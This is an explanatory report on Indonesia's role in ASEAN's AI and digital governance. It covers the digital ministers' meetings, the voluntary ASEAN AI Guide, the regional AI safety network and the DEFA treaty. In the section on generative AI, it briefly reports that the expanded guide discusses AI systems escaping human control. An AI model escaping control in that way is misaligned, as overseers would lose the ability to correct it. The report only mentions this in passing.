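# Indonesia's Digital Ministry and AI Governance in ASEAN

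## ASEAN's Digital Ministers' Meetings and who speaks for Indonesia

Indonesia is the largest member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has had eleven member states since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. The Indonesian Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) represents the country at the yearly meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers. AI was a minor item there in early 2023. By early 2026 the ministers had endorsed a voluntary guide on AI governance, put a working group in charge of the subject and backed a regional AI safety network. Economic ministers separately oversaw the talks on a binding treaty, the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). In June 2026 Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, called on ASEAN countries to develop a common AI framework, according to *Indonesia calls for joint ASEAN AI framework to bridge digital divide*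 (2026), a report by the state news agency Antara. It is harder to establish how far Indonesia wants to be bound by shared rules, because ASEAN publishes most of its decisions in the name of all its members.

### How ASEAN decides, and what its texts commit members to

The ASEAN Charter, the treaty that serves as the bloc's constitution, makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of decision-making. Digital ministers do not vote but adopt a text when no member objects, so any government can block it or hold out for softer wording. If they cannot reach consensus, the Charter lets the heads of government decide at their summit how to settle the matter. Indonesia's assent to a declaration therefore shows only that it found the wording acceptable. Separate evidence is needed to show whether Indonesia proposed that wording, argued for it or intends to change its own law because of it.

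The texts also differ in legal weight. A declaration is a political commitment to what ministers have agreed to pursue together, and a member that neglects it breaches no legal obligation. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, which keeps a database of the bloc's instruments, therefore marks the entry into force of ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) as "Not Applicable". Governments and companies may follow the recommendations in a voluntary guide in full, in part or not at all. A treaty such as DEFA, once in force, creates obligations under international law for the governments that have joined it.

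The terms "harmonization" and "interoperability" recur in all of these texts, and officials often use them together. Harmonization means making different countries' rules the same, or close to it. Interoperability lets national rules differ, provided that compliance with one is usable or recognizable under another. In a Japanese plan for cooperation with ASEAN, for example, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications proposes to work out how the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that came out of the G7, corresponds to the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. A company that already follows the Hiroshima code could then see which parts of the ASEAN Guide it satisfies. Neither text would have to change, whereas harmonizing them would mean rewriting at least one. Interoperability is therefore easier for a government to promise, especially one that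 has not finished writing its own rules.

### Two Indonesian ministries on two tracks

Komdigi was called the Ministry of Communication and Informatics (Kominfo) until October 2024, when President Prabowo Subianto took office, renamed it and appointed Meutya minister. Meutya, a former television journalist, had previously chaired the parliamentary commission that covers defence, foreign affairs and communications. The ministry's domestic work includes telecommunications, radio spectrum and the regulation of online platforms. Its place in ASEAN comes from that portfolio, since the Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) grew out of a meeting of telecommunications ministers.

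Most of the preparation happens below ministerial level, in the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM) and a parallel council of telecommunications regulators. Around the middle of each year, officials review proposed projects and budgets for the following year, and they settle the list at a retreat some weeks or months later. In August 2023, for instance, officials meeting in Bali finalized the project proposals for 2024 (ASEAN, 2023). The ministers then give their approval early in the new year. The results of the second officials' retreat of 2025 went to the ministers in Hanoi for completion (ASEAN, 2025). By the time the ministers meet, officials have usually done most of the bargaining, out of public view.

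The other track runs through the ASEAN Economic Community Council, which oversaw the DEFA negotiations. Indonesia's member is the Coordinating Minister for Economic Affairs. The digital ministers only "noted" the progress of the talks in ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2025), issued after the Bangkok meeting. The two tracks overlap at the technical level. The same statement describes ASEAN's work on digital identification, which the digital ministers supervise, as a key implementing measure for DEFA. Indonesia has a project in that field that maps electronic authentication across ASEAN. Komdigi's director general for digital ecosystems, Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, promoted it during Thailand's 2025 chairmanship of the senior officials, according to VOI's *Komdigi Affirms Indonesia Is Ready To Encourage ASEAN*.

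When Komdigi's minister endorses a regional AI text, the text is almost certainly voluntary or declaratory. Binding commitments on data and digital trade have come through the economic ministers, so support from one ministry is weak evidence of what the other would sign.

### Indonesia's 2023 chairmanship and the Boracay meeting

Indonesia chaired ASEAN in 2023 and used the year to launch the DEFA negotiations, but the Philippines chaired that year's Digital Ministers' Meeting, which it hosted on the island of Boracay on 9 and 10 February. The chairmanship of the digital ministers' meeting rotates separately from that of the bloc. VietnamPlus' *Hanoi to host 6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting in January* describes the meeting's rotation as annual.

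| Year | Host and chair of the Digital Ministers' Meeting | Chair of ASEAN |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Philippines (Boracay) | Indonesia |
| 2024 | Singapore | Laos |
| 2025 | Thailand (Bangkok) | Malaysia |
| 2026 | Viet Nam (Hanoi) | Philippines |

The next host normally serves as vice-chair. Brunei was vice-chair in Hanoi and is due to host the ministers in January 2027. Since 2023, countries have hosted in English alphabetical order, and if the order holds, Indonesia will host in 2029, after Cambodia.

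In 2023 Indonesia did chair the telecommunications regulators' council, which met in Bali that August. Kominfo's secretary-general, Mira Tayyiba, opened the session with a speech about regulation. Becky (2023), in *Indonesia Encourages Digital Innovation through Regulation at the 29th ATRC*, reported that Mira credited ASEAN countries with harmonizing the allocation of radio spectrum and encouraging cross-border interoperability, and wanted "synergy between global cooperation and regional autonomy". Harmonization is relatively easy to accept for spectrum, because neighbours who use clashing frequencies interfere with each other's networks. Countries that adopt different AI rules face no such immediate problem, and Mira's reported remarks did not mention AI.

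AI had a small place at the Boracay meeting. The ministers' formal declaration, ASEAN's *Boracay Digital Declaration* (2023), covers broadband, digital inclusion, cybercrime and recovery from the pandemic, but does not mention AI. AI appears only in the accompanying joint statement, which Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) republished as *The 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting and Related Meetings at the Philippines* (2023). In it, the ministers noted a completed study of the AI landscape and welcomed the development of a regional guide on AI governance and ethics during 2023. They also spoke of policies and regulations that would "spur the development" of AI and blockchain responsibly and securely. The emphasis was on growth and skills, with regulation in a supporting role.

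Indonesia's part in this is unclear. A caption in Manila Bulletin's *DICT hosts ASEAN digital ministers* (2023) identifies Ichwan Makmur Nasution, head of an international affairs centre, as the Indonesian in a group photograph. The newspaper published the photograph on 8 February, the day before the ministers convened, so it places him among the senior officials. A release by a Philippine official, Night Owl's *The Philippines hosts the 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2023), lists Indonesia among the nine countries at the ministers' session but does not name its delegate. According to the release, a committee under the Philippine digital department drafted the joint statement and the declaration. Both are collective documents, and neither attributes any view on AI to Indonesia.

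Singapore hosted the following meeting, where the ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on 2 February 2024.

### Bangkok, January 2025

The yearly meeting held in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025 was the first after Meutya's appointment. The ministers welcomed the establishment of a Working Group on AI Governance and an expanded edition of the ASEAN Guide that covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content.

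They then widened the working group's remit in ASEAN's *2025 Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), agreeing that the group should support the senior officials' lead on AI initiatives, including on safety, laws, regulations and standards. Other ASEAN bodies, such as those for health or education, are to consult the digital officials about their AI projects. The declaration also promotes collaboration on "comprehensive governance standards" for emerging technologies, a much more ambitious phrase than anything from Boracay. But the working group only coordinates and advises. It cannot make law for any member, and the declaration set no deadline for governments to adopt a common standard.

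Antara's *Indonesia expresses support for Bangkok Digital Declaration* quotes Indonesia's minister, Meutya, as saying that the country "fully supports the steps in the Bangkok Digital Declaration". She described them as consistent with Indonesia's aims of digital inclusion and technological innovation, and added that the benefits had to reach people in remote areas. At Bangkok, Indonesia also presented its Indonesia Digital Vision, a programme to extend connectivity, raise digital literacy and train technical talent, as its contribution to the regional effort. On the margins of the meeting, Meutya and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed protecting children on digital platforms.

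The endorsement covers the whole declaration, including its AI provisions, but it is weak evidence of a position on AI. Antara listed trusted AI governance among the declaration's contents, but the remarks it quoted from Meutya were about inclusion, innovation and access. In them, she did not ask for common AI rules or anything binding. Edwin also gave AI little attention in his remarks to the senior officials that year. He focused on online fraud and mentioned AI as one of several technologies in Indonesia's long-term digital plan.

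### The AI Safety Network

In Bangkok, the ministers also approved a planned declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network, the only new AI institution ASEAN has created in this period. The declaration was a "Priority Economic Deliverable", one of the results ASEAN aims to complete within the year, according to ASEAN (2025). Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025, and its Ministry of Digital prepared the way by leading a feasibility study and consulting the other members. The heads of government adopted the declaration at their Kuala Lumpur summit that October.

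MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a release from a Malaysian government agency, lists the network's tasks as building members' capacity, promoting research on AI safety and encouraging the adoption of safety practices. None of these tasks would let the network inspect an AI system, license a developer or penalize a government. The network will support the digital senior officials and their AI working group. Malaysia will host its permanent secretariat. The country's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed after the Hanoi meeting that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, in a statement published in Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*.

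In early 2026, the network's scope and projects were still unclear "even among member states", according to *ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting 2026* (Mah and Amjad, 2026), an account by two consultants whose firm attended the Hanoi meeting. Indonesia joined the consensus that created the network, but the initiative, the study and the secretariat are all Malaysian, so the network does not count as an Indonesian proposal.

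### Hanoi, January 2026

Viet Nam chaired the sixth meeting on 15 and 16 January 2026. Its main product was the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030, a five-year programme for regional cooperation. It succeeds the Digital Masterplan 2025, under which members had carried out 82 approved projects since 2021. The new masterplan is also supposed to guide governments as they update their national digital strategies. The ministers endorsed 17 projects for 2026.

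ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* calls AI "a new form of essential infrastructure", comparable to the physical and digital networks covered in earlier plans. The ministers agreed to deepen cooperation on AI by "advancing policy harmonisation", led by the working group and supported by the safety network. They also agreed to set up sandboxes, supervised settings for testing new systems, and wanted a stronger collective voice in global AI governance. Harmonization is the more demanding of the two goals, and the ministers explicitly applied it to AI.

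ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), from the same meeting, has a different tone. It describes the recommendations from a dialogue with AI companies as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each member could choose according to its priorities, institutions and technological maturity. This description applies to one project and is not a general rule for ASEAN, but guidance from which eleven governments choose different parts will not by itself produce similar laws. The declaration does not reconcile the two approaches either, since it has no model law, no list of provisions to align and no deadline. Mah and Amjad concluded that national decisions would continue to shape market access and regulation more than regional harmonization would. They were writing for firms that want to know where to lobby, but the texts support their conclusion.

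Indonesia's position at the Hanoi meeting can be inferred only from the collective text. The joint statement names the Vietnamese chair and the Bruneian vice-chair, and the declaration names no delegate. Mah and Amjad report distinct priorities for Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines, but none for Indonesia. Komdigi may have published its own account, as Meutya did after Bangkok. Without one, the phrase "policy harmonisation" can be attributed only to ASEAN as a whole. Indonesia did not block this reference to harmonizing AI policy, which came five months before Meutya's own appeal for a common framework, but the text does not show whether Indonesia asked for it.

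### The senior officials in Jakarta, mid-2026

Komdigi's next recorded intervention was at the officials' level, when the digital senior officials and telecommunications regulators held their joint working group in Jakarta from 29 June to 2 July 2026. Viet Nam chaired the meeting (ASEAN, 2026), so its location is as easy to misread as the 2023 chairmanship. The group carried out the middle stage of the yearly cycle, reviewing current activities and discussing projects and budgets for 2027. The official summary stressed the "transformative power of AI" and the need for collective action against threats on digital channels, but announced no new AI rules.

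Komdigi's secretary-general, Ismail, opened the meeting. According to RRI's *Govt* (2026), a report by the state radio broadcaster, he told the officials that ASEAN faced technological competition and growing concern over cybersecurity, "digital sovereignty, and the governance of emerging technologies". He proposed responding with solidarity among members, constructive work with outside partners and the Digital Masterplan 2030, which he called a "guiding framework". RRI reports that he also called for an open, secure, interoperable and inclusive digital ecosystem.

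The Indonesian-language report, JawaPos' *Komdigi*, uses a phrase that means "interconnected" rather than "interoperable". That suggests networks and services that work together more than a theory of how national AI laws should relate. JawaPos also paraphrases Ismail as wanting an ecosystem that can accommodate the member states' various interests, which leans towards flexibility. Ismail was speaking to the officials who would have to prepare a common ASEAN AI framework, less than two weeks after Meutya's appeal for one, but RRI's report of the speech does not mention it.

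## The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

The ASEAN Guide, which the digital ministers endorsed in Singapore on 2 February 2024, is an 87-page manual for organizations that build or use AI. Most of it is for companies and public agencies, and only about ten pages are for policymakers. It distinguishes developers, who design or produce an AI system, from deployers, who put one to use, and gives most of its advice to deployers. It also encourages national authorities to refer to it when writing their own policies.

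### Principles and management measures

The Guide has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. It gives practical advice on each. Under transparency, for example, a shopping platform should tell customers that it uses their purchase history to recommend goods. Under fairness, deployers should test regularly for bias and correct any they find. Where nobody can explain how a model reached its result, the Guide accepts substitutes, such as records showing that the same inputs reliably produce the same output.

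The Guide turns these principles into management practice through a governance framework with four components. The first, internal governance, covers who in the organization is responsible for an AI system. A large firm might set up an ethics board, but the Guide acknowledges that this could be too onerous for a small one. The second covers how much say people keep over the system's decisions. The third, operations management, covers the stages from defining the problem through collecting data, modelling and analysing the results to deployment and monitoring. The fourth, communication with stakeholders, includes telling users that they are dealing with AI, giving them a way to complain and considering whether to let them opt out.

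### Setting the level of human involvement

A deployer first states what the system is for. It then estimates how likely the system is to harm users or others involved with it, and how severe that harm would be. No formula determines these estimates, but relevant factors include the effects on people's lives, livelihoods and privacy, the effect on the integrity of markets, and whether the damage can be reversed. The same kind of error may therefore count as serious in a hospital but trivial in an online shop. The deployer plots the two estimates on a grid of severity against probability and uses the result to choose a level of human involvement.

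| Level | Who decides | The Guide's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person decides, and the system only supplies information | A doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of an AI prediction |
| Human-over-the-loop | The system acts, but a person supervises and can step in | A driver watches over a car in self-driving mode |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts, and nobody can override it | An algorithm recommends products to shoppers |

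A system with a low probability and low severity of harm poses minimal risk and may run with little human intervention. One that is high on both should generally have a human in the loop. The Guide defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability. Taken literally, this includes every combination except low severity with low probability, which leaves no room for the medium-risk category the Guide also describes. Companies therefore have to use their judgement for the cases in between.

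They may also consider whether human control is feasible, since nobody could approve each order in high-speed trading. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee safety, because someone who has approved hundreds of correct outputs may stop checking and miss an incorrect one.

### The questionnaire in Annex A

Annex A is a template with 39 questions, and companies can skip those that do not fit their business. The first group of questions concerns the system's purpose, and the other four follow the components of the framework. Each question has practices to consider and a blank space for the response beside it.

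A company, or its AI ethics committee, first writes down why it wants an AI system and whether the expected benefits outweigh the costs. It then records who will oversee the system, estimates the probability and severity of harm, chooses a level of human involvement and plans how to review risks after launch. The longest group of questions has 23, on data, testing, explainability and monitoring. The final group covers disclosure, opting out and feedback.

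The template has no score or pass mark, and the Guide names no authority that should receive the completed form. The form is useful to the company itself, which can use it as a record for auditors and to respond when a customer challenges a decision.

### Gojek's promotions as a worked example

Gojek, a Jakarta-based app that offers more than 20 services in several countries, is the only Indonesian organization among the Guide's six case studies. It uses AI to match drivers with orders, make maps, detect fraud and decide which customers receive promotions. The case study focuses on promotions. A model identifies the customers most likely to use the app more if they get a discount, gives them priority and estimates what the campaign will cost.

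Gojek divides responsibility between two teams. Data scientists build the model, retrain it weekly and propose how to allocate the discounts. Campaign managers define the discounts, set the budget and report any change in the model's performance. Before deployment, Gojek tests each version on a fixed set of data and checks that the results vary only within an acceptable range. After deployment, it watches for falling accuracy, which may mean that customers' behaviour no longer resembles the training data.

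The case study does not assign a level of human involvement, but the grid suggests one. If the model misjudges a customer, that customer misses a discount, a minor harm that the next campaign can correct. If such errors are also rare, the system poses minimal risk and could run with the human out of the loop, like the product recommendations in the table. If they are common, a literal reading of the definition would make a coupon system high risk, which is almost certainly not intended. Gojek's arrangement has elements of human-over-the-loop, because the campaign managers control the budget and monitor the results.

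The assessment would change if the model persistently withheld discounts from one ethnic group or district, because that would be discrimination. Fraud detection could also need more human control. If Gojek suspended a driver over a false alarm, the driver would lose income, so a person should probably review the alert first. The case study does not explain how Gojek acts on these alerts.

The Gojek case study is weakest on communication. Gojek treats customers' responses to promotions as "implicit feedback", which helps the company improve the model but gives customers no information. The case study does not mention telling customers that AI chose their discounts or giving them a way to object, although the Guide recommends both disclosure and feedback channels.

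### Advice to governments, and what the 2024 edition leaves out

The Guide has five recommendations for national governments: train workers, support AI start-ups and the wider industry, fund research, promote tools that help businesses apply the Guide, and teach the public about AI. It does not recommend passing an AI law. For the region, it recommends forming a working group on AI governance, adapting the Guide to generative AI, and compiling cases that show how organizations apply the Guide.

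The Guide has no legal force and, according to its conclusion, changes nobody's rights or obligations under national law. It covers "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", which excludes purely military systems but seems to include technology with both civilian and military uses. The 2024 edition is limited to what it calls traditional AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend. It lists six risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and convincing errors, but leaves detailed guidance for later. However, one of its Singaporean case studies covers government products built on large language models.

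### Singapore's draft and Europe's campaign

According to the web page *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the authority led the drafting of the guide, which involved extensive consultations with member states, partner governments and industry.

The Guide also draws much of its content from Singapore. Its four components have the same headings as those in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary code whose second edition appeared in January 2020. ASEAN adapted Annex A from the self-assessment guide that accompanies that code. Three of the six case studies are Singaporean.

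While Singapore was preparing the guide, the European Union was promoting stricter rules. The EU and its members sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, according to BusinessWorld's *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, a reprint of a July 2023 Reuters story. The EU wanted its proposed AI Act to become a global benchmark, and the officials argued for requirements such as disclosing AI-generated content. South China Morning Post's *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark* says Singapore and many other countries preferred to "wait and see" to avoid stifling innovation.

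In October 2023, Reuters reported in *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* that a confidential draft of the Guide was circulating among technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. Reuters called the approach business-friendly and a setback for the EU. *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (Wang, 2024) also presents the Guide as a departure from European rules, with more emphasis on innovation and cultural sensitivity. The published text has no category of unacceptable risk, which the EU uses for practices it bans. Its drafters did consult the EU's voluntary 2019 ethics guidelines and a UNESCO recommendation, drawing on European principles but leaving out the EU's legal mechanisms.

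### What Indonesia contributed

Indonesia chaired ASEAN in 2023 but not the digital ministers' meetings, so the chairmanship did not put it in charge of the Guide. The Guide describes itself as the joint work of all member states and attributes no passage to any of them. Its identifiable Indonesian content is the Gojek case study and an entry for the 2022 Personal Data Protection Law in a list of national privacy laws. Gojek is a private company, and the Guide does not record who proposed the case study. Kominfo may have influenced the wording during the consultations, but the text does not show whether it did.

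Indonesia supported a voluntary regional text but was also open to binding rules at home. In December 2023, two months before the endorsement, its government announced plans for a comprehensive national AI law at some future date, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### The Working Group and the guide to generative AI

ASEAN acted quickly on two of the regional recommendations. Digital officials set up the Working Group on AI Governance at a retreat in Phnom Penh in March 2024, and IMDA chairs it. The group develops regional frameworks, conducts joint research and organizes training. It is also ASEAN's contact point on AI for outside partners such as the United States, China and Japan, according to MDDI's *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting*. The group held its fourth and fifth meetings in Singapore in June and September 2025, alongside a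 Microsoft seminar and a training programme with Google. Indonesia can take part as a member state, but Singapore led the drafting of the Guide and leads the working group that builds on it.

The group's main product so far is the expanded guide on generative AI, which ASEAN (2025) published on 17 January 2025. It supplements the 2024 edition and takes up the six risks listed there. Its recommendations cover nine areas:

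- accountability
- data
- trusted development and deployment
- incident reporting
- testing and assurance
- security
- content provenance, meaning ways to establish where a piece of content came from
- research on safety and alignment
- AI for the public good

Unlike the 2024 edition, the expanded guide addresses its recommendations to ASEAN-level policymakers and expressly excludes advice to national governments. It proposes that ASEAN explore a common understanding of what counts as an AI incident, a list of preferred testing tools, and benchmarks that reflect the region's languages and cultures. It also discusses longer-term dangers, such as AI systems helping people build biological weapons or escaping human control. The guide describes a broad consensus, as of January 2025, that current systems could not yet escape control.

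These proposals are also voluntary, and most involve sharing knowledge or agreeing on terminology. They could still make common rules easier to adopt later, because governments that define "incident" differently cannot easily compare reports or set the same reporting requirements.

The expanded guide again reflects Singapore's influence, as MDDI states that it drew on Singapore's generative AI framework. Member states submitted the four case studies, which come from Viet Nam, Thailand, Singapore and the consultancy Accenture, whose experts also advised on the text. None is specifically Indonesian. The Indonesian language appears mainly as one of those supported by SEA-LION, a family of language models that Singapore developed for the region and that is also expanding into Javanese and Sundanese.

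### The argument over voluntary rules

The main argument for a voluntary guide is that ASEAN's members differ too much for a single binding standard. Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, a study for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, points out that ASEAN has no central legislature and that its members' regulatory capacities vary widely. On the World Bank's 2021 measure of the rule of law, the high-income members averaged the 89th percentile, while Myanmar was near the 6th. Rules strict enough to make much difference in Singapore would be hard to enforce in Myanmar.

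Governments also wanted to avoid discouraging investment. ASEAN (2024) described the Guide as a "market-driven approach" that balances the economic advantages of AI against its risks. A country that hopes to attract AI companies is less likely to drive them to a neighbour with guidance than with strict rules.

Companies can ignore the Guide without penalty. Fong broadly supports this voluntary approach but accepts that its flexibility could make the Guide ineffective. Large firms have reputations to protect and the staff to follow it, but careless or fraudulent firms, which may pose the greater danger, have little reason to comply. Fong therefore calls for legislation against crimes committed with AI and legal remedies for harm, starting with changes to existing laws such as those on copyright.

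Cost is a problem even for willing firms. Fong cites research showing that compliance costs more per employee in the smallest firms, which may have to hire consultants for work that larger companies do in-house. Specialists are also scarce. According to one industry survey, the Asia-Pacific region was short 2.7 million cybersecurity professionals in 2023. Fong suggests phasing in safeguards according to risk and helping small businesses with temporary tax breaks or matching grants for training. Fong also thinks the working group should have a short list of priorities and a timeline of milestones.

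Fong's figures suggest that large Indonesian companies are relatively confident. In a 2023 Cisco survey, 71% of Indonesian respondents rated their organizations as fully or moderately prepared for AI, compared with 48% in Singapore. But Indonesia's government trailed Singapore's in a separate readiness index. The Cisco survey measured business leaders' perceptions and covered only organizations with at least 500 employees, so it reveals little about the small firms that worry Fong most. Fong's study appeared four months after the Guide was endorsed and relies on existing surveys and indices, so it identifies likely obstacles but does not measure how many firms adopted the Guide.

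The Guide is voluntary, but its recommendations can become binding through contracts or national law. It advises deployers to write transparency obligations into their contracts with developers, which would bind the developers who sign them. A government could also copy the Guide's risk levels into national law. In January 2024 the Philippine speaker, Martin Romualdez, said that the Philippines wanted ASEAN to adopt a framework like its own draft legislation and might pursue this as chair in 2026, according to DW. By July 2026, the AI text that ASEAN was preparing under the Philippine chairmanship was a leaders' declaration on AI and the growth of small businesses, as ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026) records.

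Use of the Guide by Indonesian firms or ministries would be more informative than Indonesia's endorsement, but it is hard to trace because nobody has to register or report it. Juwita (2025), in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, told Jakarta Post readers about the expanded guide and noted that adoption was voluntary, but press coverage does not show that anyone adopted it. Gojek's testing and monitoring fit the Guide well, but the company was already doing both when ASEAN published it. Better evidence would be an Indonesian firm that adopted the Annex A questionnaire after February 2024, or a ministry that wrote the Guide's risk levels into its own rules.

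## The Digital Economy Framework Agreement, from Indonesia's 2023 chairmanship to its signing in 2026

DEFA, which all eleven ASEAN members signed in Manila on 14 November 2026, is a treaty, whereas the ASEAN Guide is voluntary for companies and governments. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, described DEFA as the bloc's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It covers digital trade, payments, cross-border data, cybersecurity and AI, among other subjects. Indonesia launched the talks as chair and can claim more credit for DEFA than for any of ASEAN's AI texts. The treaty is therefore a good test of how far Indonesia will accept binding regional rules.

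### The economic agenda of the 2023 chairmanship

Indonesia chaired ASEAN in 2023 under the slogan "ASEAN Matters: Epicentrum of Growth". Its economic programme had three themes: recovery from the pandemic, the digital economy and sustainability. Talks on the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) were a priority under the digital theme. On 3 September, the Economic Community Council endorsed a negotiating framework in Jakarta. Airlangga Hartarto, the Coordinating Minister for Economic Affairs, represents Indonesia on the council. On 5 September, the heads of government issued a statement on the planned agreement at their Jakarta summit, according to ASEAN's *Key Documents*.

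Indonesia launched the negotiations, but ASEAN had already committed to holding them. According to the negotiating framework, which ASEAN published, the bloc made that commitment in the Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap, and its leaders repeated it in 2021, when Brunei was chair. Indonesia may also have influenced the framework's wording, which includes a promise to secure the region's position as a "growth epicentre". Indonesian accounts often give the country more credit than this. Antara News' *ASEAN digital economy could reach US$2 trillion through DEFA* (2026) describes the agreement as "initiated by Indonesia", and the headline of Akhir (2026), *Diprakarsai RI, Negara Anggota Resmi Teken ASEAN DEFA*, makes the same claim.

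The framework gave negotiators nine elements to consider.

| Element | Aim in the 2023 framework |
|---|---|
| Digital trade | Electronic trade documents and processes that work across borders |
| Cross-border e-commerce | A fairer and more efficient market for digital goods and services |
| Payments and e-invoicing | Payment and invoicing systems that can connect with each other |
| Digital ID and authentication | Digital identities that members can recognize mutually |
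| Online safety and cybersecurity | Closer cooperation and protection for parties to a transaction |
| Cross-border data flows and data protection | Easier data transfers and frameworks to protect privacy |
| Competition policy | Consistent guidelines on enforcement |
| Cooperation on emerging topics | Mechanisms for regulators to cooperate on subjects such as AI |
| Talent mobility and cooperation | Easier movement of digital workers between countries |

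AI appeared in the list only as an example of an emerging topic, and the aim was cooperation between regulators rather than common rules. The list was "without prejudice", so a member that endorsed it had not yet accepted any obligation. The framework required the agreement to be "structurally flexible" to account for members' readiness, and set a target of finishing the talks by the end of 2025.

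Some companies hoped for firmer commitments. Annabel Lee of Amazon Web Services called for "high standard digital trade rules" and consistent regulatory standards across the region, in a statement accompanying Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *ASEAN launches negotiations on ASEAN DEFA and bolsters regional economic integration* (2023).

### From launch to signature

Thailand chaired the negotiating committee, which held its 14th round in Jakarta in October 2025. On 24 October, the economic ministers announced in Kuala Lumpur that they had "substantially" concluded the talks. In trade diplomacy, this usually means governments have settled most of the main questions but may not yet have a finished text.

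The committee negotiating the agreement had reached its 18th meeting by March 2026, according to *DEFA*, a collection of reports by the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune. That month Marie Sherylyn Aquia, a Philippine trade official, said that delegates were still negotiating several articles, BusinessWorld reported. On 7 May the ministers met in Cebu and directed their senior economic officials to resolve the remaining issues. The officials did so in Manila between 27 and 29 May, according to their chairperson's statement (ASEAN, 2026). Lawyers then reviewed the text.

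Airlangga signed for Indonesia in November. *Teken ASEAN DEFA di Manila, Pemerintah RI Bidik Ekonomi Digital* (Ridwan, 2026) reports that his ministry presented the treaty as a continuation of the agenda Indonesia had promoted as chair. The talks had overrun their target date by five months. Official accounts do not identify which governments held out over which articles.

### Which commitments are likely to bind

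techUK's *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, a briefing by a British technology trade association, noted in June 2026 that the full text was not yet public. Labour groups criticized a lack of transparency when the ministers signed in November, the Daily Tribune reported. The officials' statement of May 2026 lists the subjects of the agreement but quotes none of its articles. The evidence on its provisions therefore comes mainly from official summaries and from analyses that predate the signing, and neither can settle the exact wording.

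That wording matters because a binding treaty can contain articles that require very little. A government breaches the treaty if it does something the text says members "shall not" do, but a breach is much harder to prove when members only "recognize the importance" of a goal or "endeavour" to reach it. The 2019 ASEAN Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which DEFA replaces, is also a treaty, but on data it commits members only to work towards removing barriers to cross-border flows. Members also agreed not to make foreign companies keep their computing facilities in the country, but this commitment is subject to each member's own laws.

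DEFA's firmest known commitment is a ban on import duties on digital transmissions such as downloaded software. According to techUK, this gives companies some certainty after a similar moratorium at the World Trade Organization lapsed. Indonesia retained the right to require customs declarations for digital imports, which is the clearest known example of it protecting its own policy options in the treaty. Declarations are not a tax, but they let the government track what is entering the country and keep in place part of the system it would need to charge duties if it were ever allowed to.

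JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, gives the most specific reading of the AI provisions. JETRO expected them to establish cooperation and the sharing of good practice "but lack binding obligations", because most members had no AI regulations of their own to align. The report dates from November 2025, six months before officials settled the text, so the final articles could be stronger, though nothing in the later summaries suggests that they are. The May statement includes AI among "emerging technologies", much as the 2023 framework did. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026), a Straits Times report, describes DEFA as establishing "common rules" on several subjects including AI, but a rule that regulators should exchange information would fit that description. DEFA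 probably obliges Indonesia to discuss AI regulation with its neighbours and lets it decide what that regulation contains.

JETRO also expected the agreement to protect source code, the human-readable instructions from which software is built. Such protection stops a government from demanding a company's code as a condition of entering its market. It could also affect AI policy, since a regulator may want to inspect the code of a system it suspects of causing harm. JETRO predicted national security exceptions that governments could invoke without challenge. Its forecast is less reliable on source code than on AI, because JETRO says the protection "mirrors" the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade treaty between ASEAN members and five partners. RCEP does not ban forced disclosure and only lists source code as a subject for dialogue.

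RCEP is a better guide to the data provisions. It generally bars governments from preventing companies from transferring data abroad for business, but allows any measure that a government itself considers necessary for a legitimate public policy objective. RCEP forbids using this exception as a disguised restriction on trade, so JETRO slightly overstated its reach in concluding that it permits practically any restriction. However, members cannot take a complaint to a panel, because the treaty's dispute settlement system does not cover the electronic commerce chapter.

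JETRO thought DEFA would probably follow this model and that Indonesia, Viet Nam and Thailand would keep their existing requirements to store data inside the country (data localization). techUK likewise expected a ban only on "unnecessary" localization. Such a ban would do little to restrain Indonesia if each government could decide for itself what is unnecessary.

### Letting ready members go first

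DEFA allows any of its eleven members that are ready to proceed with an initiative while others join later, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, explained after the signing. He said this would allow ASEAN to progress "not at the slowest member", Cepeda reports. As an example, Gan said countries prepared to allow data transfers in a particular sector could do so among themselves, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

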